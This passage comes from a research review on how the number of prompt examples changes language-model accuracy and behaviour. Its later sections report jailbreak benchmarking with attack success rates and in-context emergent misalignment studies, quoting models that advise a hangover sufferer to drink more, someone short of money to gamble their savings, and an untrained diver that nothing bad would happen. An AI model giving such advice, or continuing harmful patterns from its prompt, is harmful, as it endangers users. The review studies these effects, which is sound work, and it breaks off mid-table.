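| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 96% | 96% | 61% |

SmolVLM-2B lost little accuracy on the real names but learned almost nothing about the arbitrary ones, so a flat curve does not mean that a model is using its examples well. Qwen2-VL-7B learned the arbitrary names slowly, scoring 31% with two examples, 57% with four and 80% with 16. The first example can therefore reduce accuracy even though the benefit takes several examples to appear, as in the invented table above.

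Rostami attributes a model's susceptibility to its training in following instructions rather than to its size. Llama 3.2 11B collapsed even though it was the largest open model in the study. But the evidence about training is indirect, because Rostami did not compare models that differed only in that training.

Three of the four commercial models held up, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 88% to 12% with four examples before partly recovering. It still learned arbitrary names and sorted the drawn shapes perfectly. This result comes from one run with at most 40 images. The commercial models tend to answer at length, and Rostami added a stricter one-word instruction only for the arbitrary names, so badly formed answers could explain part of the drop.

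Examples with correct labels agree with what the model learned in training, so it is odd that the paper describes the collapse as a conflict between the two. The size of c × (e − d) explains the pattern more simply, since a model with a poor default can't get much worse. On ScienceQA, a multiple-choice science test, Qwen2-VL-2B scored 18% without examples and 29% with 16, probably because the examples showed it the answer format. On VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs, its score fell from 70% to 62%.

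Rostami then tried to repair Qwen2-VL-2B by training a small add-on only on drawn shapes with arbitrary names. An add-on at the point where the model combines images and text raised the score with 16 examples and arbitrary names from 34% to 71% on photographs and from 18% to 60% on clothing. A similar add-on in the model's last layers failed even on the shapes. Rostami concludes that the fault lies where the model combines images and text. But the add-on taught the model a skill it had lacked, and a new skill can make up for a fault elsewhere. Attempts to make a robust model collapse by interfering where it combines images and text had only a weak effect.

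### Copying and shortcuts in text

Models also copy answers when the examples contain only text and numbers. In *CME-SpectrumBench*, Wong, Tennyson and colleagues (2026) usually give a model three simulated physics spectra with their answers, then ask it to analyse a fourth. In preliminary tests, models sometimes repeated an example's answer instead of working out the new one. Wong and colleagues therefore made sure the correct answer never matched an example's, so copying could not raise a score.

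More generally, a model can learn a shortcut, relying on a feature that only happens to go with the right answer. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, planted a neutral word or sentence in examples with one label, then added it to test cases with the other label. When the planted word was "movie", GPT-2 Large's accuracy on film reviews fell from 63% to 22%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Planting the word or sentence in one of eight examples did more harm than planting it in four. The larger models in each family mostly lost more accuracy than the smaller ones, although all of them are small and old by current standards.

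These losses are weak evidence for the disturbance view in particular, because the word in the planted prompts was correlated with the label. A model that uses examples as evidence would also give the word some weight.

*Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) offers a better test because it uses ordinary examples with nothing planted in them. The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. A tempting shortcut is to say yes whenever the second sentence reuses the words of the first, but this fails on pairs such as "The actor was encouraged by the lawyer" and "The actor encouraged the lawyer".

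Three random examples barely changed Llama 2 70B's accuracy on a standard test, from 57.7% to 57.8%. But accuracy fell from 40.7% to 3.6% on pairs where the word-overlap shortcut gives the wrong answer, and rose from 66.9% to 100% on pairs where it gives the right one. The examples had made the model rely on word overlap almost completely, and the standard test did not detect this. GPT-3.5 similarly fell from 83.8% to 38.7% on the misleading pairs, while its score on the standard test improved. GPT-4 barely changed, from 100% to 99.3%.

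The terse format of the examples may have been part of the cause. When the three examples included written analysis, Llama 2 70B scored 66.2% on the misleading pairs and GPT-3.5 scored 75.3%. Both models seem to have skipped useful reasoning when the examples showed only answers. But Gemini Pro scored lower with analysis (64.5%) than with only answers (92.9%), so adding reasoning to the examples does not always help.

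### Reasoning in the model's own style

If examples disturb a model by making it imitate unfamiliar reasoning, examples in its own style should do less harm. Chung and colleagues tested this by changing the source of the solutions in the prompt. They had models attempt each training problem up to ten times, then built prompts from the models' correct solutions, their wrong solutions, or their first attempts, whether right or wrong. They compared these prompts with ones that used the dataset's solutions or a stronger model's.

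The models' own solutions, even those with wrong final answers, usually worked better as examples than the dataset's. On geometry, Llama 3.1 8B scored 35.6% with 16 of its own wrong solutions and 23.6% with 16 from the dataset. With 90 examples, the scores were 36.1% and 32.8%. This is hard to explain under the simplest form of the evidence view, in which 90 wrong answers should push a model towards wrong answers. But a solution with a wrong final answer can still contain mostly sound steps.

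Reasoning from a stronger model had a less consistent effect. The table gives Qwen3-8B's accuracy on number theory problems, averaged over five orderings of the examples.

| Author of the solutions | 16 examples | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | 83.5% | 85.2% | 88.0% | 86.9% |
| Qwen3-8B itself, first attempts | 83.6% | 87.4% | 91.1% | 88.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 86.3% | 89.6% | 88.2% | 81.2% |

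Chung and colleagues describe a model's own solutions as consistently better examples than a stronger model's, but here the stronger model's solutions worked better at 16 and 32 examples. They did worse only when more were added, and the final score with them was 8 points below its peak. A few examples of better reasoning seem to help, but many may override the model's own style. Scores fell between 64 and 128 examples regardless of who wrote the solutions, so some of the decline probably has another cause, such as prompt length.

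Because the comparison starts at 16 examples, it cannot show whether a model's own solutions improve on its default performance or only disturb it less than human-written solutions do.

Another of their tests suggests that models don't blindly imitate the reasoning in their examples. Chung and colleagues kept all the geometry questions and answers but replaced the working in every example with the working from the first one. With 16 examples, this made almost no difference. With 128, Qwen3-8B's score fell from 67.0% to 65.8% and Qwen3-14B's from 73.1% to 70.6%. These drops amount to about 6 and 12 problems in a test of 479 and could be chance, though Chung and colleagues take them as proof that the models use the steps in the examples. A model that blindly imitated its examples should have done far worse, because 127 of the 128 showed the working for a different question.

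### Reports about reasoning models

If this view is right, examples should be especially likely to hurt reasoning models, which write out long working by default. Early reports suggested that they do. Nori, Usuyama and colleagues (2024), in *From Medprompt to o1*, tested OpenAI's o1-preview on medical exams. Without examples, it scored 96.0% on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Five examples lowered that score significantly. Across a wider range of medical tests, the effect varied, but examples lowered scores on average. Examples had been one part of Medprompt, an earlier method that raised GPT-4's MedQA score from 78.9% to 90.2%, but GPT-4 had much more room to improve.

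OpenAI advised users of its first reasoning models to start without examples and add them if needed, The Decoder reported. *A Preliminary Study of o1 in Medicine* (2024) cites similar advice that examples may not help o1 because it already reasons step by step. *Challenges in Ensuring AI Safety in DeepSeek-R1 Models* (2025) relays reports that few-shot prompts often lowered DeepSeek-R1's performance and made it too dependent on the examples.

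Direct tests of DeepSeek-R1 have produced conflicting results. In *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the model sorted Amazon reviews into five levels of sentiment, and its accuracy rose from 76.8% with no examples to 91.3% with 30. But ten random examples made the model worse at simple algebra. The results probably differ because the model already got nearly all of the algebra right without examples, whereas the line between a four-star and a five-star review is a convention that examples can show.

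Examples often make little difference to a strong model. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) tried several ways of choosing eight worked examples and found that results were usually the same as or worse than with no examples. Changing the number of examples rarely helped, apart from slight gains on school mathematics. The paper concludes that worked examples mainly show strong models what format to use.

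Guidance for 2026 models no longer warns against examples, but it does not recommend them either. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, which covers models released in November 2026, gives no advice about worked examples in prompts, though it suggests supplying a reference image for design work. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* recommends short prompts that describe the desired result and leave the method to the model. That advice fits the view that the model's default behavior is already good, but it concerns instructions rather than demonstrations.

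Chung and colleagues report some of the few results for a recent commercial model given many examples. GPT-5.2 scored 76.0% on geometry with 16 dataset solutions and 75.8% with 128, while its score on detective stories rose from 80.5% to 85.7%. In geometry, the order of the examples mattered more than their number. With the same 16 examples, GPT-5.2 scored 80.4% when each led smoothly into the next and 72.7% when the transitions were abrupt. There is no score without examples, so we can't tell whether GPT-5.2 would have done better without them. The same question is open for the GPT-6.2 models.

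### When the default is wrong

If examples can draw a model away from a good default, they should also be able to draw it away from a bad one. Wang, Wu and colleagues showed that they can in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (October 2026), using pictures that contradict what models have learned to expect. For instance, when a picture shows a peacock with three legs, models often answer that it has two.

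Their five tasks were counting animals' legs, naming colours, naming the shapes of traffic signs, judging which way an object faces, and judging where one object is relative to another. Some images were ordinary, and in others the expected answer was wrong. The prompts contained a balanced mix of answers and, where possible, of both kinds of image. If examples taught only the answer format, accuracy should have risen equally on both kinds.

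Giving Qwen3-VL 235B 16 examples raised its accuracy by 27.2 points on the altered images and 2.9 points on the ordinary ones. The 32B version gained 15.1 points on the altered images and lost 1.6 on the ordinary ones. Models of around 30 billion parameters from four other families also improved overall, by 11.5 to 30.3 points.

Counting gives a real case of the same examples helping a poor default and harming a good one. With 16 examples, the 32B model's accuracy rose by 32.6 points on animals with an unexpected number of legs and fell by 7.0 points on ordinary animals. If s is the share of altered images in a test, the overall change is

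32.6 × s − 7.0 × (1 − s)

which is zero when s is about 18%. A test with more altered images than that would show that examples help. A test on ordinary wildlife photographs would show that they hurt, even though the model and the examples were the same.

Wang, Wu and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the models and found that examples in the prompt shifted the models' attention from the parts of an image that identified the animal to the parts that showed its legs. With no examples in the prompt, blocking the identifying parts raised Gemma 4 31B's counting accuracy from 40.9% to 58.8%. Blocking the same number of random parts helped less. Evidently, the model's expectations about the animal had kept it from counting as well as it could.

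Examples did not reliably help when the underlying skill was weak. On plain pictures of 8 to 16 shapes, where no expectation could mislead the model, examples had an erratic effect and made results worse for some counts. Smaller models also benefited less, and Qwen3-VL 8B's accuracy on objects facing an unusual way fell by 11.5 points with 16 examples.

The ordinary images are a fair test of whether examples disturb a large model that already does well. The 235B model got worse on them in only one of the five tasks, counting, which was also the hardest. Large losses from correct examples may therefore mainly affect small models and skills that a model performs unreliably. Claude Sonnet 4.5's collapse is the most striking exception, and that test is worth repeating with more images and a stricter answer format.

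## The view that many reported peaks are artefacts of testing

Badly formed answers may explain part of Claude Sonnet 4.5's collapse, and similar doubts apply to many other shot-count curves. The fourth view is that the way researchers test a model creates the peak, and that the model itself may respond to extra examples steadily or hardly at all.

A shot-count curve usually plots five to eight scores. To get each score, an experimenter draws examples, orders them, runs the model on a few hundred test cases and has a program or another model mark the answers. Every step adds error, and few researchers repeat every step. If six scores differ only by chance, the highest has a two-in-three chance of falling at one of the four middle counts, which makes the curve seem to rise and then fall.

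Marking errors can change the shape of an accuracy curve even when there is no random variation. Suppose a model sorts 80% of messages correctly at every shot count, but the marking program can't read 2% of its correct answers with no examples, 5% with 20 and 25% with 100. Measured accuracy would fall from 78% to 76% to 60%. If the program missed the same share at every count, the curve would be lower but still flat.

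### A parser error larger than the effect

Dwivedi and Soni found an error of this kind in their own experiment in *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*. They had five models sort 200 news articles into World, Sports, Business and Science/Technology, with up to eight examples in the prompt. They scored the answers with a parser, a short program that looks for the category in the model's answer. The table gives macro-F1 scores.

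| Model | 0 examples | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash Lite | 0.886 | 0.896 | 0.922 | 0.917 | 0.898 | 0.912 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.845 | 0.825 | 0.875 | 0.871 | 0.891 | 0.897 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.525 | 0.865 | 0.866 | 0.842 | 0.835 | 0.553 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.877 | 0.695 | 0.820 | 0.704 | 0.746 | 0.695 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, original parser | 0.796 | 0.542 | 0.366 | 0.304 | 0.256 | 0.513 |
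| Llama 3.3 70B, corrected parser | 0.907 | 0.757 | 0.635 | 0.715 | 0.785 | 0.781 |

Llama 3.3 70B often wrote a sentence of explanation instead of a bare category. The original parser found no category in 19.5% of its answers when the prompt had no examples and in 76% when it had five. Correcting the parser raised the score at five examples by 0.53, or 206%, and moved the lowest point of the curve from five examples to two. That increase was about twice the largest drop that remained after the correction.

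That remaining drop, from 0.907 to 0.635, is too large to be explained by the choice of articles. The 95% confidence intervals are 0.864 to 0.945 without examples and 0.574 to 0.694 with two. Dwivedi and Soni conclude that the model's classification did get worse, since the corrected parser found a category in every answer, both with and without examples. But that category may not always have been the model's final answer. The parser takes the first category name in the response, regardless of capitalization, and "world" and "business" are ordinary words. A response that began by mentioning the business side of football would count as Business even if it concluded that the category was Sports.

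The published code also doesn't fit the explanation of the error. The original parser, as printed, looks for category names anywhere in the answer, so it would have found "World" in the sentence that the paper gives as a typical failure. A stricter parser probably produced the low scores. The category also comes too late in that sentence to fit within the experiment's limit of 20 tokens per answer.

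Misread explanations are unlikely to account for the whole drop, though, because they were most common at five examples, where the corrected score had already recovered to 0.785. The pattern of parser failures also counts against Dwivedi and Soni's account of the recovery, that a few examples make the model deliberate and more examples bring it back to short answers. The original parser failed more often at three and five examples than at two, so the answers were apparently not getting shorter as the score recovered.

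The results have other possible explanations because the experiment covers one task, uses one fixed set of examples at each count and sorts the examples by category. One, two or three examples can't cover all four categories, and models tend to repeat the labels they have seen. Llama 4 Scout's fluctuation between one and three examples suggests that the particular examples affected it more than their number did. Dwivedi and Soni acknowledge this possibility and suggest that the model's architecture, which sends different inputs through different parts of the network, may be responsible. They attribute Llama 3.1 8B's collapse at eight examples to malformed answers, which would make it a formatting failure.

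### What an average curve hides

A different set of examples might have produced a different curve. Schoch and Ji (2025) measured this variation in *Monte Carlo Sampling for Analyzing In-Context Examples*. They drew 20 examples at random, shuffled them, and tested a model after adding each one. They repeated this for 20 orderings of each of five draws, which gave 100 curves for each combination of model and dataset. The eight models had between 160 million and 13 billion parameters, and the eight datasets included film reviews and MNLI.

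The average curves were smooth. Most of the improvement came within the first eight examples, and performance then levelled off, as earlier studies had found. The individual curves fluctuated up to 20 examples, and the best score could come at any count. An experimenter with only one of these curves could have reported a peak at 3, 11 or 17 examples, depending on the draw.

On nearly all the models and datasets, one example could make performance much better or much worse than none, depending on the example. If a study tried only one choice of example and performance fell, that is weak evidence that single examples hurt performance in general.

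Schoch and Ji then used the averages to pick examples for Llama 2 13B on the QNLI test, choosing the six with the best average scores across orderings and counts. Prompts made from these six gave steadier results than prompts made from random examples, but lower accuracy once a prompt had more than one example. High scores in one search may not carry over to a new prompt, and the same could be true of a "best" shot count.

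The models in this study are small and old, and each test used at most 256 items, so some of the jumps might shrink in larger tests. But the order of examples still matters in newer models with much longer prompts. Upasani and colleagues found that accuracy varied by 2% to 3% when they reshuffled the examples in a many-shot prompt, and that averaging over several orders gave steadier results.

### How far chance can spread six scores

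Even with perfect marking and no effect of order, a score depends on which test items the experimenter happened to use. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of an accuracy p measured on n independent items:

SE = √( p × (1 − p) / n )

At 90% accuracy on 200 items, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 200), or about 2.1 points. If an experimenter tests six shot counts that make no real difference, each on a fresh set of 200 items, the gap between the highest and lowest scores averages about 2.5 standard errors, or 5.4 points. A curve that peaked at 92% and ended at 87% would therefore not be unusual.

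Most experimenters reuse the same items at every count, which makes the comparison more precise. If an item is hard, it tends to be hard at every count, so it lowers all six scores together and leaves their differences alone. For two scores A and B, Miller gives

SE of the difference = √( SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B )

where r is the correlation between the two sets of marks across items.

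| Correlation across items | Standard error of a difference | Average gap between highest and lowest of six |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (different items) | 3.0 points | 5.4 points |
| 0.5 | 2.1 points | 3.8 points |
| 0.8 | 1.3 points | 2.4 points |

Only the items whose marks change affect the difference in accuracy. If 8 of 200 answers go from right to wrong between 5 and 20 examples and 4 go from wrong to right, accuracy falls by 2 points. The standard error of that fall is about 1.7 points, so it could easily be chance.

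*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of models and found that the standard error of the difference between two models' scores on the same items is usually close to that of a single score, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5. One model's answers at two shot counts are probably more strongly correlated than the answers of two different models, so the 0.8 row may be more realistic. Gemini Flash Lite's six scores in the news experiment span 3.6 points, about what chance would produce at a correlation of 0.5. Dwivedi and Soni accept that the model's gain could be due to chance and estimate that they would have needed at least 700 articles to detect a gain of 0.04 reliably.

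Models can also answer the same item differently each time. Wang calculates that two models scoring around 50% on HumanEval's 164 programming problems must differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant if the analysis ignores that both models answered the same problems. Comparing them problem by problem lowers the threshold to 8 points, and averaging several answers to each problem lowers it to between 2 and 4.

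Dwivedi and Soni set their models to always choose the most likely next token and describe the resulting scores as exact, but the scores are exact only for the articles and examples in their study. Miller advises against using this setting to reduce noise because it can increase the variation between items.

Reusing items doesn't remove the error from an unlucky set of examples either. A larger test would only measure that set's bad effect more precisely. Confidence intervals that account only for the choice of articles, like those in the news experiment, are therefore too narrow for a claim about shot counts. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small, so the true ones are about 1.7 to 2.5 times as large.

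### Judges in place of parsers

A language model can grade answers that a parser would misread. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates and found that much of their apparent sensitivity to wording came from rigid answer matching. Under rigid matching, the rankings of four open models had an average correlation of only 0.31 across templates. When a language model graded the answers instead, the average correlation was 0.92.

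Rigid marking can also make a change to the prompt look more useful than it is. In *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers*, Gemma 4 often failed to put its final mathematics answers in the required box. Its score rose when a model rewrote the prompts using earlier failures, but much of the gain disappeared when another model extracted the answers. Examples can also teach the required format, so marking errors may exaggerate the rise at the start of a shot-count curve as well as the fall at the end.

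A judge's preferences can also change with the wording of its instructions. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reworded the instructions to two judges without changing the meaning. GPT-4o-mini preferred the same answer under both wordings on 8 of 10 questions, and GPT-4.1-mini on 7 of 10. Ten questions are too few for a precise rate, but the results support the advice in *JudgeSense* (2026) to measure a judge's sensitivity instead of assuming that it has none.

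The choice of judge can decide the result of a safety test. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight kinds of attack on three small models, with 50 harmful requests. One kind succeeded in 96.0% of cases when any answer without a refusal phrase counted as a success, but in 2.7% when the judge was a model that also rated how specific and convincing the answers were. The researchers read one model's answers and found that 31 of 50 only restated the request.

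The number of attempts matters too. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 90 attempts is about 60%. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 7B the 50 requests without any attack. With one attempt each, none succeeded. With 100 attempts each, the success rate was 100% according to the check for refusal phrases, 50% according to the model judge, and roughly 42% according to a person reading the answers. They did not repeat the whole experiment or validate the model judge, so these rates are approximate.

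Nguyen and colleagues did not vary the number of examples, but their results show two things that could distort a plot of harmful responses against that number. Long prompts can make a model give confused answers, which a judge that looks only for refusals would count as harmful. The measured rate could then rise with the number of examples even if the model gave no more real help. Allowing more attempts at some numbers of examples than at others would also distort the plot.

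### A test that could establish a turn

Drawing many sets of examples would be the most important change. Schoch and Ji's method of growing each set one example at a time works well because neighbouring points on a curve then differ by one example instead of a whole new set. Each set should contain an even mix of labels, and counts too small to include every label need a separate analysis.

Suppose that the change in accuracy between two shot counts varies by 3 points (one standard deviation) from one set to another, and that the choice of 200 shared items adds a standard error of 2.1 points. With S sets and N items,

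SE = √( 3² / S + 2.1² × 200 / N )

| Example sets | Test items | Standard error of the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 3.7 points |
| 1 | 1,000 | 3.1 points |
| 20 | 200 | 2.2 points |
| 20 | 1,000 | 1.2 points |

With only one set of demonstrations, testing on five times as many items barely helps. Experimenters should use the same items at every shot count and analyse the differences item by item. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes a repeated-measures analysis of variance, a single test for differences among several models on the same questions. This test would work equally well for six shot counts, and running it before comparing pairs of counts would guard against picking out the pair that happens to differ most.

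The experimenter should then find the peak on one sample and measure the fall from it on another, with new items and new example sets. This removes the bias that comes from picking the highest score. If six demonstration counts are equally good, the highest of their scores averages about 1.3 standard errors above the true value. In the example with separate items, that is 2.7 points, so the curve would seem to fall by about that much even if the number of demonstrations had no effect.

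To rule out marking errors, researchers should save the answers, report the share that are unreadable at each demonstration count, and check some answers by hand. For tasks with a fixed list of labels, they can avoid the parser by comparing the probabilities the model gives each valid label. Miller recommends using these probabilities where possible because they also remove the randomness of single answers.

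A null test would check the whole procedure by comparing two random groups of example sets with the same shot count. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses a null test for a different purpose. If the analysis often found a difference between the groups, its error bars would be too small. Blank padding would then show whether a confirmed decline came from prompt length.

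### Which declines would probably survive

Qwen2-VL-2B's 51-point drop with the first image example is almost certainly not an artefact of testing. The drop is more than four standard errors, Rostami drew new examples for the test images, and bad formatting played no part. Another model in that study, LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B, fell from 72% to 4% with eight examples, but at least 90% of its answers were malformed, so its score is a poor measure of how well it could still recognise the images.

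Ministral 3 8B's 19-point loss on competition mathematics when given three random worked solutions is also convincing. *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* reports spreads of only 1.1 and 2.4 points for the two scores over five runs, with different examples for each problem. Qwen2.5-72B's decline on MNLI is probably not an artefact of testing either, because it is an average over several random draws of examples.

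The decline in code translation is probably not an artefact of testing for the two Gemini models with clear falls. Each of the 30 language pairs needs its own examples, so one unlucky set can't be responsible. However, for the 12 language pairs with published totals, Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues count between 44 and 137 fewer valid attempts than the planned 3,000. This needs checking, because if most of the missing attempts came from the longest prompts and counted as failures to compile, they could account for the whole fall.

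Examples probably do lower Llama 3.3 70B's score on news articles, since all five sets of examples lowered it by at least 12 points compared with no examples. The dip at two examples and the later recovery are much less certain, because they depend on comparing single sets, some of which left out categories.

The gradual declines in sorting software requirements are harder to judge. The larger dataset, PURE, left about 1,200 sentences for testing, enough to detect a fall of 2 or 3 points, but Tang and colleagues give no error bars for their curves. They retested each model on ten different splits of the smaller dataset, but only at its best number of examples. This check supports the height of the peaks but not the falls after them. Gemini 1.5 Pro's loss of about four problems out of 100 on MATH500 could easily be due to chance.

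## Whether broad misbehaviour rises and falls with the number of examples

The four views first differ on what happens when the examples are bad. On the evidence view, misbehaviour should rise steadily with the number of examples. On the length view, it should vary with the length of the prompt, and on the disturbance view, it should appear mostly with the first few examples. A sceptic would expect any change of direction in the curve to disappear in tests with different examples.

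In-context emergent misalignment is a good test because, unlike in many-shot jailbreaking, the user asks an ordinary question and still gets a harmful answer. In *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*, Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3 Max 16 examples of bad advice about extreme sports. The model then told someone with a hangover to have another drink or exercise intensely. None of the examples mentioned hangovers, so the model had generalised from them. Betley and colleagues first described this kind of generalisation in 2025, in models they had fine-tuned on narrow sets of bad examples such as insecure code.

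### Rates with 16 examples

Afonin and colleagues tested 11 models from Google, xAI, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. Each prompt held 16 questions with harmful answers from one field (medicine, finance or extreme sports), followed by one of 48 open-ended questions. They left out open-ended questions that touched on the same field as the examples. GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 100 for coherence and for alignment with human values. They discarded answers that scored below 50 for coherence and counted the rest as misaligned if they scored below 30 for alignment.

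They then repeated the test on nine of the models with false but harmless statements from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. One example was that London gets much more rain than New York.

| Model | Misaligned answers after harmful advice | After false statements |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 21.4% | 24.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12.5% | 15.9% |
| Grok 4 | 6.4% | 7.7% |
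| Grok 4.1 Fast | 6.4% | 4.5% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 1.6% | 3.8% |
| Qwen3 Max | 1.1% | 1.3% |
| Kimi K2 0905 | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B Instruct | 0% | 0% |

The paper's summary range of 1% to 24% leaves out the models that scored zero. Without examples, the judge marked only one answer from these models as misaligned, and that answer suggested legal ways to keep a neighbour off a lawn. The examples therefore caused nearly all the misbehaviour. Larger models gave misaligned answers more often than smaller ones from the same family in five of nine comparisons, and less often in only one.

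In an earlier test, Betley and colleagues gave GPT-4o up to 256 examples of insecure code and saw no emergent misalignment. The choice of code may explain this better than the choice of model, because insecure code also had no effect on the four Gemini and Qwen models that Afonin and colleagues tested. After so many code examples, Qwen3 Max answered the hangover question with the start of a web server program.

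Afonin and colleagues suggest that the examples set up a conflict between answering safely and continuing the pattern. To test this, they added a short instruction to the start of the prompt. "Prioritize Safety" cut Gemini 3 Pro's rate of misaligned answers after false statements from 24.2% to 1.2%, and an instruction to prioritise the context raised it to 41.2%. The rates for Kimi K2 Thinking and Qwen3 Next 80B Thinking also fell with the first instruction and rose with the second. Grok 4's rate fell with the safety instruction but did not change with the context instruction. These results are weak support for a conflict, because any model that follows instructions might react like this. The models' written reasoning is stronger support. Among the misaligned answers they examined, 67% came with reasoning that mentioned harm, danger or recklessness, so the models often recognised that an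 answer was bad and gave it anyway.

### The same words as behaviour or as documents

Bad text in a prompt does not have this effect by itself. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) presented sets of eight harmful answers in two ways, word for word the same. In one prompt, each answer followed a user's question, and the prompt ended with an open slot for the model's reply. In the other, the answers appeared as excerpts from documents for the model to consult. They used ten sets about finance and ten about sports, and put 64 questions to Gemini 3.1 Pro after each.

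With the financial advice, 30.6% of answers were misaligned after demonstrations and 0.6% after documents. With the sports advice, the figures were 32.3% and 0.8%. All 20 sets showed a gap. The gap was almost as large on the 35 questions unrelated to money, physical risk, health or crime. People who labelled a sample of answers without knowing which prompt had produced each one found a similar gap.

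Liu and colleagues then varied the presentation of one set of financial advice more finely.

| Presentation of the same advice | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 37.5% |
| Documents | 0% |
| Questions and answers labelled as negative examples | 0% |
| Log of an assistant's answers | 3.9% |
| The same log, with a request to continue in its style | 52.3% |
| Documents, with the same request | 68.0% |

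A request to continue in the style of safe documents produced no misaligned answers, so the effect needs both bad content and a cue to continue it. For some models, the apparent source of the text also matters. When asked to continue a pattern of bad financial advice, Grok 4.1 gave misaligned answers 35.2% of the time if the advice appeared as its own earlier replies, and 1.0% of the time if it appeared as the output of a software tool. Gemini 3.1 Pro continued the pattern in both cases.

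These results suggest a narrower version of the evidence view, in which bad examples count as evidence about a model's next answer only if the prompt presents them as behaviour to continue. The number of harmful passages in a prompt is therefore a poor guide to the model's behaviour unless we also know how the prompt frames them.

GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed no gap because they gave no misaligned answers in either condition. Each condition had about 32 answers, which is enough to rule out a rate like Gemini's, but a model with a true rate of 5% would still score zero about one time in five. Several open-weight Qwen and Mistral models also showed no consistent gap, even with 128 examples, and mostly refused or became incoherent. Broad misbehaviour has therefore been shown to vary with the number of examples only in certain models, chiefly Gemini, and neither study covers models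 released after August 2026.

### A rise to 32 examples and a fall by 64

Afonin and colleagues found that the share of misaligned answers grew in both models they tested as they increased the number of false statements from 2 to 32, more steeply in Gemini 3 Pro than in Kimi K2 Thinking. Two false statements, one about matadors' red capes and one about how much of the brain people use, were enough for Gemini to advise a user who needed money quickly to gamble their savings at a casino.

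The rise doesn't continue in their results for 64 examples of harmful advice. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave misaligned answers 8% of the time after medical advice, 2% after sports advice and 17% after financial advice. Its average of 9% is close to the 9.9% it had with 16 examples. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged under 4%, down from 11.5% with 16 examples. The comparison is rough because the two tests counted answers slightly differently. The paper also includes a misaligned answer that Gemini 2.5 Flash gave after 256 examples and one that Gemini 2.5 Pro gave after 1,024. The effect can therefore persist in very long prompts, but single answers don't show how common it is.

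Liu and colleagues found a fall in Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table gives the misaligned share of its coherent answers after demonstrations.

| Number of examples | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 48 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | 40.6% | 39.7% | 39.7% | 27.4% | 9.4% | 14.1% | 7.8% |
| False beliefs | 3.3% | 16.1% | 14.3% | 17.2% | 15.6% | 9.4% | 12.7% |

The same texts presented as documents gave 0% at every count, apart from a single 1.6%.

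The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because the clear rise comes from examples containing false statements and the clear fall from examples of financial advice. In Liu and colleagues' study, false beliefs also led to more broad misbehaviour with 4 examples than with 2, and then the rate stayed roughly level.

The fall for financial advice is too large to be due to the choice of test questions. The percentages are consistent with about 64 answers for each number of examples, which gives the 33-point fall a standard error of about 7 points. The small rebound at 48 examples could easily be chance.

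The choice of examples is a more serious problem. Liu and colleagues used only one set for this experiment, and they warn that the fall could come from which examples they chose or from the longer prompt, instead of the number of examples. In their main experiment, with eight pieces of financial advice, the gap between demonstrations and documents ranged from 11 to 41 points, depending on the set. Changing the examples but not their number can therefore move the rate almost as far as the whole fall.

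### What could bring the rate down

One possible cause is that the model recognises the pattern as a test or an attack. A careless user might mistake two pieces of terrible financial advice for good examples, but 64 look deliberate. Liu and colleagues report that refusals rose in the longer prompts, which is the most direct support for this explanation. The explanation also fits the results for false beliefs, which are less blatant than advice to gamble with a child's education fund and showed no clear fall.

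Recognising a test does not always make a model behave better, though. Afonin and colleagues quote reasoning in which Gemini 3 Pro stated that the user was "clearly setting up a test" of whether it would endorse misinformation. The model then told an untrained diver that nothing bad would happen. In another run with the same question, its reasoning prioritised safety, and its answer listed burst lungs and drowning among the dangers. If recognising a test causes the fall in misbehaviour, models should mention a test more often as examples are added, and those mentions should increasingly lead to safe answers. Neither study reports those counts.

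A second explanation is that Bayesian updating alone, without any suspicion, can make broad misbehaviour rise and then fall. The proof that it cannot make the curve turn down applies to outputs like the examples, in this case more bad financial advice, but not to an answer about hangovers. Suppose a model gives a prior weight of 98.9% to an ordinary assistant, 1% to an assistant that is reckless about everything, and 0.1% to one that is reckless only about money. Each bad financial example is five times as likely from the wholly reckless assistant as from the ordinary one. It is 1.1 times as likely from the assistant that is reckless only about money as from the wholly reckless one, because the wholly reckless one would sometimes talk about other things.

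| Number of examples | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on "reckless about everything" | 1% | 20% | 77% | 82% | 69% | 32% | 2% |

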